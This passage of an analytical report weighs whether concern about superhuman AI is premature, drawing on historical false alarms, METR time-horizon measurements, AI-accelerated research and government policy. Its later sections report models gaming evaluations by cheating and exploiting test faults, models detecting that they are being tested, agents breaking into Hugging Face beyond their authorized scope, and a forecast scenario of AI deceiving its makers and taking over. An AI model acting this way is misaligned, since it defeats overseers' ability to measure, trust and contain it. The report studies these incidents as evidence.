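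The scientists understood how to make the new organisms but not how the organisms would behave. Some feared gut bacteria that caused cancer, and others feared bacteria that could digest cellulose, the main material in plants. The evidence was so thin that the participants themselves often called the risks speculative. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that an artificial organism would compete badly with natural ones and so wouldn't threaten the public. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind and voted against the final document at Asilomar.

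Watson and Davis turned out to be right about the danger, which Grace describes as "close to non-existent". The guidelines became less strict as evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few limits on research. Scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar should have known the danger was so small. But people can want to check for a danger even if they think it's unlikely, so the lack of harm doesn't show that those at Asilomar were wrong to be careful.

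It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. The biologists relied partly on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, but it was tougher than they believed. Grace imagines that an organism escapes about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilization. Rules that work well against small accidents may therefore be nearly useless against the kind of disaster Bostrom has in mind.

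The false alarm delayed some promising research by several months, but it also had benefits. Many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle dangerous microbes, and Asilomar forced them to. The public trusted the scientists more, and Congress never passed a law to control the research. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, thinks that worry about artificial germs also distracted people from natural ones, which he considers more promising as weapons even now.

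Asilomar shows that people can act usefully on a risk they don't understand, but it is weak evidence about whether they can do so decades ahead. The experiments were ready to run, and Baltimore says the participants spent hardly any time on dangers more than five years away. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the technique.

Such restraint is rare even when the danger is close. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign. Restraint is more likely when the field is small and respected scientists support it, which helps to explain why Berg succeeded and Szilard failed. The French team might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. Berg believes that people in America lost interest in banning the research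 once they saw that it could make money, and AI companies have long known this about their own research.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything out of atoms, including copies of themselves. If such a machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours:

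2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler warned that a tough self-replicating machine that escaped might spread like pollen and consume the living world, an idea that became known as "grey goo". Such machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials long before.

Drexler had some grounds for thinking that self-copying molecular machines were possible, since bacteria are full of molecular machinery and copy themselves. But nobody knew how to build an artificial one. He expected somebody to develop the technology eventually, so instead of asking for a ban, he wanted responsible people to get there first and prepare defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy went further in a widely read essay in *Wired* in 2000, arguing that people should give up some lines of research altogether.

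The best-known critic, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible, not that it was too early to worry about them. He said that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to place single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and the two men never agreed.

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no good evidence that anyone could make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and thought regulators had more urgent problems. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, tiny specks of material that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until people knew more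 about them.

Drexler revised his own warning in the same year. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory wouldn't need any machine that could survive and copy itself in the wild. Equipment fixed in place and supplied with special chemicals would be simpler and more efficient. On this view, grey goo couldn't be created by accident, because building it would require solving many difficult problems that a manufacturer would have no reason to solve. They thought people should worry more about the deliberate use of molecular manufacturing to make weapons.

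The warning about self-replicating machines led to no law against them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, wrote voluntary guidelines asking designers not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers gave up nothing by following them, because nobody could build such machines. The alarm mostly used up attention and goodwill. Drexler came to regret the phrase "grey goo" and complained that the fear had turned scientists and funders against the kind of research he wanted.

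Nordmann's complaint that speculation uses up scarce ethical concern applies here, since the nanoparticles were real, unlike the replicators. However, public alarm about grey goo also helped create demand for the inquiry that covered nanoparticles. Drexler later learned from further work on the design of molecular factories that his original fear was largely mistaken. Someone who had refused to think about the subject until it was better understood couldn't have found that out.

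### Overpopulation

The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968, begins by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, he wrote, and no emergency programme could prevent it.

Some of Ehrlich's premises were sound. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and it did double from 3.5 billion to 7 billion by 2011. India had just been through two severe droughts and depended on American grain. But he assumed that farmers couldn't keep up, and they did. Famines in the 1970s killed many people, perhaps more than a million in Bangladesh alone, but nothing close to hundreds of millions.

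Higher yields were the main reason Ehrlich's forecast failed, though birth rates also began to fall in most of the world. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred short, productive wheat in Mexico, and Indian farmers were already planting it when Ehrlich's book came out. India's 1968 harvest broke all records, and some towns closed their schools to store grain there. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge doesn't excuse the forecast, because the seeds already existed.

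Ehrlich's critics argued that he was wrong, not that he was worrying too early. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find substitutes for anything that became scarce. In 1980 Simon and Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over ten years. All five became cheaper when adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich paid. One decade of metal prices can't settle an argument about population, but Simon had been willing to test his view.

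Fear of overpopulation supported much harsher measures than any in the other three cases. Ehrlich thought the United States should have backed a proposal to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials carried out more than eight million sterilizations in one year. Many people agreed only because they would otherwise have lost wages, housing or permits, and a later official inquiry counted over 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. In 1980 China adopted its one-child policy, partly because of alarming projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned about Western models of population and resources. The policy lasted 35 years, and local officials forced many women to have abortions.

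The belief that catastrophe was certain and close made coercion look like the lesser evil, though Ehrlich's book didn't cause these policies. India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, and China's leaders had their own reasons. The coercion was probably unnecessary. In Brazil, the average number of children per woman fell by more than half between the 1960s and the 1990s, though the government never limited family size.

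### What made a false alarm expensive

The table compares the cases on how well people understood the danger and on what they did about it.

| Warning | Was the mechanism understood? | How soon could the danger have arrived? | Could people reverse the measures? | What did the measures cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | Not in 1934, but largely by 1939 | The bomb came 11 years after the patent | Yes, by publishing | Delayed papers |
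| Recombinant DNA | How to make the organisms, but not how they would behave | At once | Yes, and they did | Months of delayed research |
| Nanomachines | Only in outline | Decades, if ever | Yes, they were voluntary | Attention and goodwill |
| Overpopulation | Population growth, but not food supply | Within about ten years, according to Ehrlich | Often not | Millions of coerced sterilizations, and deaths |

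These cases are evidence against the second premise, that poor understanding makes action wasteful or harmful. The biologists at Asilomar had almost no data and demographers had good data, yet the people who acted on fears of overpopulation did more damage. The biologists' false alarm did little harm. They treated their rules as temporary, planned to revise them, and relaxed them as they learned more. Officials in India and China acted with much more confidence, and their policies kept people from having children, which could not be undone.

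These cases suggest that people need to understand a problem much better before imposing something irreversible than before pausing or investigating. They also show that knowing the mechanism is useful even without a date. In the timing model, early work has value only if it fits the real problem. Szilard's tests on iridium wouldn't have fit it, but his plan for secrecy fit much better because it didn't depend on which element would sustain the reaction.

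A precaution that was easy to take in 1975 isn't necessarily easy for AI. Molecular biologists gave up some experiments during a delay of a few months, but a pause of the same length today would cost AI companies a great deal of money and might benefit any competitor that didn't join. The 1974 moratorium was also reversible only because people kept it short. If it had lasted ten years, patients would have waited longer for medicines such as synthetic insulin.

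### The warnings people remember

We can't judge how often early warnings are right from four cases chosen because they are well known. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, and Ehrlich because his forecast was very wrong. Hardly anyone remembers inventors who warned a war office about weapons that never worked, or scientists who worried about a problem that their colleagues quietly fixed. People also make the famous cases neater as they retell them. Wellerstein says that Szilard's patent looks visionary only if you ignore everything in it that was confused or wrong.

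Mistaken reassurances are also easy to forget. The blog post *Don't Worry* describes an article, published two years before the Manhattan Project, that told readers not to worry about chain reactions in uranium. The sceptics' record might look worse if people listed mistaken reassurances as carefully as they list mistaken prophecies.

Grace looked for early efforts that had worked, but her studies provide little encouragement. She asked Wellerstein whether he knew of anyone else who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He mentioned people who, at the end of the Second World War, foresaw wars fought with nuclear rockets, but said they did little about it beyond investing in the rockets. This may mean that early action usually fails, or just that few people try it. MIRI exists to encourage early work on AI, so it had no obvious reason to make the record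 look worse than it is.

A danger that people avert also looks like a false alarm afterwards. If Borlaug and his funders hadn't feared famine, more people would probably have starved, and Ehrlich would look less foolish. Ehrlich can't take credit for preventing those deaths, though, because he said no emergency programme would be enough. With recombinant DNA we can be more confident that the danger was small, because biologists gradually removed the restrictions, did far more experiments, and saw no disaster. It would be reckless to remove a precaution against losing control of a superintelligent machine to see whether it was needed, since a single failure might be permanent.

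## What measurements and observations of current AI systems add

Biologists learned that recombinant organisms were fairly safe by making them and watching what happened. Nobody can do that with superintelligence yet, but researchers can measure existing AI systems and how quickly they are improving. These measurements are relevant to the prematurity argument's third premise, that human-level and superhuman AI belong to a distant, poorly understood future. Assessing that premise requires separate evidence about how far off such AI is and how well it is understood.

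### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster.

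METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. In simplified notation, the curve is

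p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, but the example shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

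The first paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success would fall to 50% is longer than any METR has tested. The estimate then depends on a few results and on an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer.

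METR therefore added much longer tasks. It published the results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the new tasks.

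In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

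A 2.3-fold error matters less than it seems if growth is exponential. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours. It would have to double 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which would take 20 months at the recent pace and a little over three years at the original one. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter, getting there would take only about four months longer at the recent pace. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but anyone who expects human-level AI to be many decades away now has to explain why it would stop or why these tasks are a poor guide.

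### A second series

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each test has a difficulty and each model an ability, and finds the values that best explain all the scores. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

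The units are arbitrary, so the rate of increase matters more than the level. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and about every 3.7 months at 16.4.

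The two series agree closely, but they aren't independent, because both follow the same models and rely on tasks that a computer can mark. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests of this kind often stop being useful within two years, because models reach the top score or the questions leak into the training data.

### Tasks on a test and tasks at work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear standard of success, which most jobs lack. METR also compares models with people who are new to a project, and somebody who knows the project well might finish the same task up to ten times faster. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar growth in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different starting points.

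Naam argues that the charts are therefore badly misleading about real work. Google and OpenAI have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers give them. From these, he calculates that agents are 80% reliable on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the capabilities index are 33 to 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts suggest.

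OpenAI's figures look better for AI on tasks that agents complete about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. This means the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

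A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around three hours, much lower than the forty hours on METR's chart. But OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well, and that alone might account for most of the gap. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so neither the level nor the growth is exact. Naam is right that a long horizon on tests doesn't make an AI system a reliable colleague. His evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that human-level AI is far away because, as he says himself, even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

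Tasks that depend on judgement may be a bigger obstacle. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of extinction forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch similarly tested six models on real work from its own office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

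A plausible reason for this pattern is that developers improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding success. Success is easy to reward when a computer can check the answer, but hard when nobody can say for years whether a research idea was good. If judgement improves only slowly, human-level AI could be much further away than the horizons suggest. We can't yet tell how quickly judgement improves, because METR has only just started to measure it.

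OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains why outside researchers doubt this. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but only 62.7% without special software that OpenAI's rivals can't use. The organization that runs the test says even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are far simpler than the real world. AI systems still do office work below the standard of an ordinary employee, so human-level AI hasn't arrived.

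### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A steady trend might become steeper if AI systems help build their successors. This is a measurable version of Bostrom's fast takeoff, and until recently the evidence seemed to be against it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research progress "by less than a factor of 2". The company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring if the speedup reaches twofold.

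METR (2026) had already reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and found that it didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. It also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment* on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It thought AI was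 probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), so the company's August statement was only just defensible. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed its line, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

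Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Toby Ord thinks the public evidence supports a speed-up factor of only about 1.4, because one model in the series came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading.

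Anthropic's staff report far larger effects on their own work. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, but the staff's estimate could be right and still be consistent with METR's. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the whole process would be about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the process would be only 2.2 times as fast. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and a runaway feedback loop would require AI to take over the remaining 45% as well.

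METR found no strong sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI's researchers still attribute most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. One of them said he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

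A small experiment avoids some of these problems by assigning people to AI models at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with a single task that a computer can score, but its result doesn't depend on what people believe about their own productivity.

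The evidence supports a moderate speed-up, probably between Ord's figure and METR's. Rodriguez reports a stronger conclusion from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Building it that soon would require AI to overcome its weakness in judgement almost immediately, and nothing METR was able to publish shows this happening.

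Sarma and colleagues suggested two observations that should make people give up the assumptions behind long timelines: AI that completes several-week software projects by itself, and AI that carries out more than half of AI research. By late 2026 the best models could do a week's work on well-defined tasks, and by Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research under human supervision in August. Neither condition had been met, but both looked much closer than they had a year earlier. It is no longer reasonable to be certain that human-level AI is distant, though it could still take decades if judgement turns out to be very hard to train.

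### Two scenarios and their grades

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has twice written detailed forecasts about AI, and they are unusually easy to check. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the darker of its two endings, AI has killed almost everyone by 2030.

Early in 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity that could be measured, they compared how far it had moved with how far the scenario said it would. Overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%". If the predictions are otherwise right, an event that the scenario puts in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen in about May 2029 at the first pace and November 2028 at the second, a year or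 so later than predicted.

Authors who grade themselves can choose which predictions count and how generously to read the vague ones. Numerical predictions leave less room for this, and readers on LessWrong had already checked some of them in August 2025. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of that month. Actual scores had risen from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. One reader also pointed out that the scenario's steeper curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had so far managed 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

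These outside checks fall on both sides of the authors' own grade, so that grade seems fair. The authors also had an interest in looking right, yet they concluded that their scenario had moved too fast. On one point it may have been too slow, since it didn't have the pace of AI research doubling until early 2027. But the grades cover only the scenario's opening. Nobody can yet grade the later part, in which AI deceives its makers and takes over, and a good score on bug-fixing is little evidence either way.

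Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He correctly predicted that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars training ever larger language models, that chatbots would become popular, and that programmers would get better results by having models work through problems in steps. He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He thought AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta played at a strong human level in 2022. He also thought that useful AI assistants would arrive only in 2026. He predicted that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories, but this has happened to a much smaller extent.

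This is a remarkable record for a five-year forecast, and it is evidence that people can say useful things about where AI is going. But people remember the forecast because he did well, and nobody has scored everyone else who wrote about the future of AI in 2021. His successes, like those of the best forecasters in earlier decades, mostly came from extending a trend that was already visible, and he was less accurate about the effects on society.

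### What the theory of 2014 missed

Current AI systems differ in important ways from those Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. He considered several routes to superintelligence, including self-improving programs, computer copies of human brains and the genetic enhancement of people. He didn't foresee how far companies would get by training a program to predict text and then rewarding it for good answers.

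When Bostrom worried about disastrous goals, he assumed that people would have to write a goal down. But language models learn what people usually mean before anyone trains them to pursue a goal, so they rarely misunderstand a request as badly as the machine in his example, which is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into smiles. He also thought one project might pull far ahead of all others. In 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, although METR's assessment shows that the best ones may stay inside a company for months before anyone outside sees them.

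Much as he and others warned, models often find ways to score well without doing what their makers wanted. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model on its standard setup. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test and sometimes used methods that the instructions ruled out. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts, so gaming the objective now also makes it harder to measure what AI can do. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which makes this unflattering result more credible.

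This problem hasn't simply gone away as models have improved. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is very good at producing what an automatic grader will score highly and surprisingly bad at working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's opinion, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company needed to do more work to make the new models pleasant to work with.

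Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires this ability. Having it doesn't show that a model has hidden aims, but it makes a long record of passed tests less reassuring.

### Early signs or ordinary failures

The most serious evidence comes from agents that did things nobody had authorized. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently because it might hold material related to their hacking test. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Dario Amodei said that smaller incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his company, Anthropic. OpenAI later abandoned the release of GPT-6.1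 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Amodei treats the July incident as a warning about loss of control. The agents attacked another company as a step towards a harmless goal, which is the pattern instrumental convergence predicts. Systems from more than one developer behaved this way, so one team's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

Evidence also supports Michael Jordan's reading that this was bad engineering. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, in an environment with a weakness that somebody should have found. The agents didn't try to seize resources for the long term or resist being switched off, and the people in charge were able to stop them. Ordinary software also does unexpected damage when someone gives it more access than it needs, and security engineers have known for decades how to limit that damage.

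The readings are largely compatible, because a model that pursues its objective too single-mindedly becomes dangerous only when the barriers around it fail. But they lead to different predictions about more capable models. If the problem is ordinary engineering, better barriers should make such incidents rarer and milder even as models improve. If it is an early form of the danger Bostrom described, more capable models will get past barriers that held their predecessors, and the same mistake will do more harm each time. A few months of incidents can't show which prediction is right. OpenAI's response fits the engineering view, and the working time it records for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of what happened in July.

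Trends in task length cannot settle whether it is too early to worry about human-level and superhuman AI. A time horizon measures how well a system does on tasks that people have set and can finish themselves. A problem that no human can solve has no human working time, so the scale cannot cover problems that only a superintelligence could solve. A time horizon also doesn't show what a system would do if nobody could correct it. A model with a horizon of a day might, with the wrong access, do much more harm than a dependable assistant with a horizon of a year.

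The third premise has therefore held up better on understanding than on distance. Researchers can say fairly precisely how quickly AI is improving at programming, but not why a particular model cheats on one test and not another. In 2014 it was reasonable to argue that it was too early to do useful experiments on machines that game their objectives. Such machines exist in 2026, so researchers can now experiment on them, and they sometimes observe this behavior without setting out to study it.

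## How governments have weighed speculative AI risks

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across American federal agencies. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", mainly because it thought the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems people could already see, and to fund research on longer-term ones.

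If the Council was right, a government could ignore the dispute over whether it is too early to worry, because both sides would want it to do the same things.

In its covering letter, the Council also called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, or before late 2036. The evidence it cited was less clear. In one footnote, it reported expert opinion ranging from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If the chance is even by 2040, it can hardly be very low by 2036. The Council seems to have discounted the survey because AI researchers had so often been too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was about chess.

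Obama took a similar position in a WIRED interview that appeared online the same day, according to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence*. In the excerpt the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, he says he told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, and joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. If it took three or five decades to develop, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

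This plan works only if somebody is watching for the right signs and knows how to respond. The Council recommended that officials monitor milestones in AI and report on them regularly, but nobody had decided in advance what the government should do when developers reached one. Researchers at workshops and meetings held for the report suggested looking for a robot that does all the housework as well as a person, a single method that replaces several specialized ones, and learning that transfers from one task to many others. Developers have arguably passed the last two, since language models now translate, write programs and answer medical questions with a single method, and apply what they learn on one task to others. Household robots still lag behind people.

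The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for public comments that June and received 161. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But he also called for urgent research on making AI safer, and suggested that governments consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people can't keep up. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that officials should avoid alarming language because nobody could quantify the risk. Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics, including how to stop machines from taking their objectives too literally and how to make sure people can interrupt them. The Council's claim that both sides wanted much the same thing was reasonable at the time, because Bostrom,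 the best-known person worried about superintelligence, was proposing research that sceptics could also support.

### Where both sides want the same policies

The claim still holds for the decision to fund research. A model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product even if it will never threaten anyone, so research on cheating is useful either way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call for more research on AI risks, although they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that it will escape human control. But they want the money spent differently, because they think researchers study dangerous abilities too much and know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

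Both sides also want governments to monitor progress, but their timelines call for different kinds of monitoring. A yearly report is enough if human-level AI is decades away. Sarma and colleagues argue that if it might arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments would be too slow, and governments should track several indicators in real time. Officials would also need to see models before companies release them.

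Narayanan and Kapoor list reporting harmful incidents among the policies that would help however AI turns out. People who worry about losing control of AI agree, but they would also want reports of near misses, such as an agent that escaped a test environment without causing harm. Adding near misses to a reporting law would add little burden, so the disagreement here is small.

People who disagree about whether fears of advanced AI are justified can agree on audits until a model fails one. If the fears are unjustified, it may be enough to publish the result and let customers decide. If they are justified, somebody has to stop the company from using the model, perhaps even internally, and an audit that can stop a release already limits development.

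The 2016 claim is false for limits on development. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defences against one kind of risk can make another worse. Requiring licences for powerful models, or banning models that anyone can download, might help contain a superintelligence. But such rules would leave fewer companies in control of AI, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more. Making powerful models widely available would spread that control and help people defend themselves against ordinary attackers, but it would be a terrible idea if the models were hard to control.

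The Council's claim therefore becomes less true as AI improves. While powerful systems are far away, nobody needs to decide whether to stop one, and people who worry about AI can agree with people who don't on research and monitoring. They disagree once a system exists that one side wants to stop. Even agreement hasn't been enough to produce action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had still done nothing concrete about transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, though both camps support all three.

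### The evidence dilemma and California's two bills

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" that governments face because AI can change faster than scientists can study it. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people. The 2026 edition kept the idea and reported that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which worsens the dilemma because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

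In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a disaster, such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

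Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, even though smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system was making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

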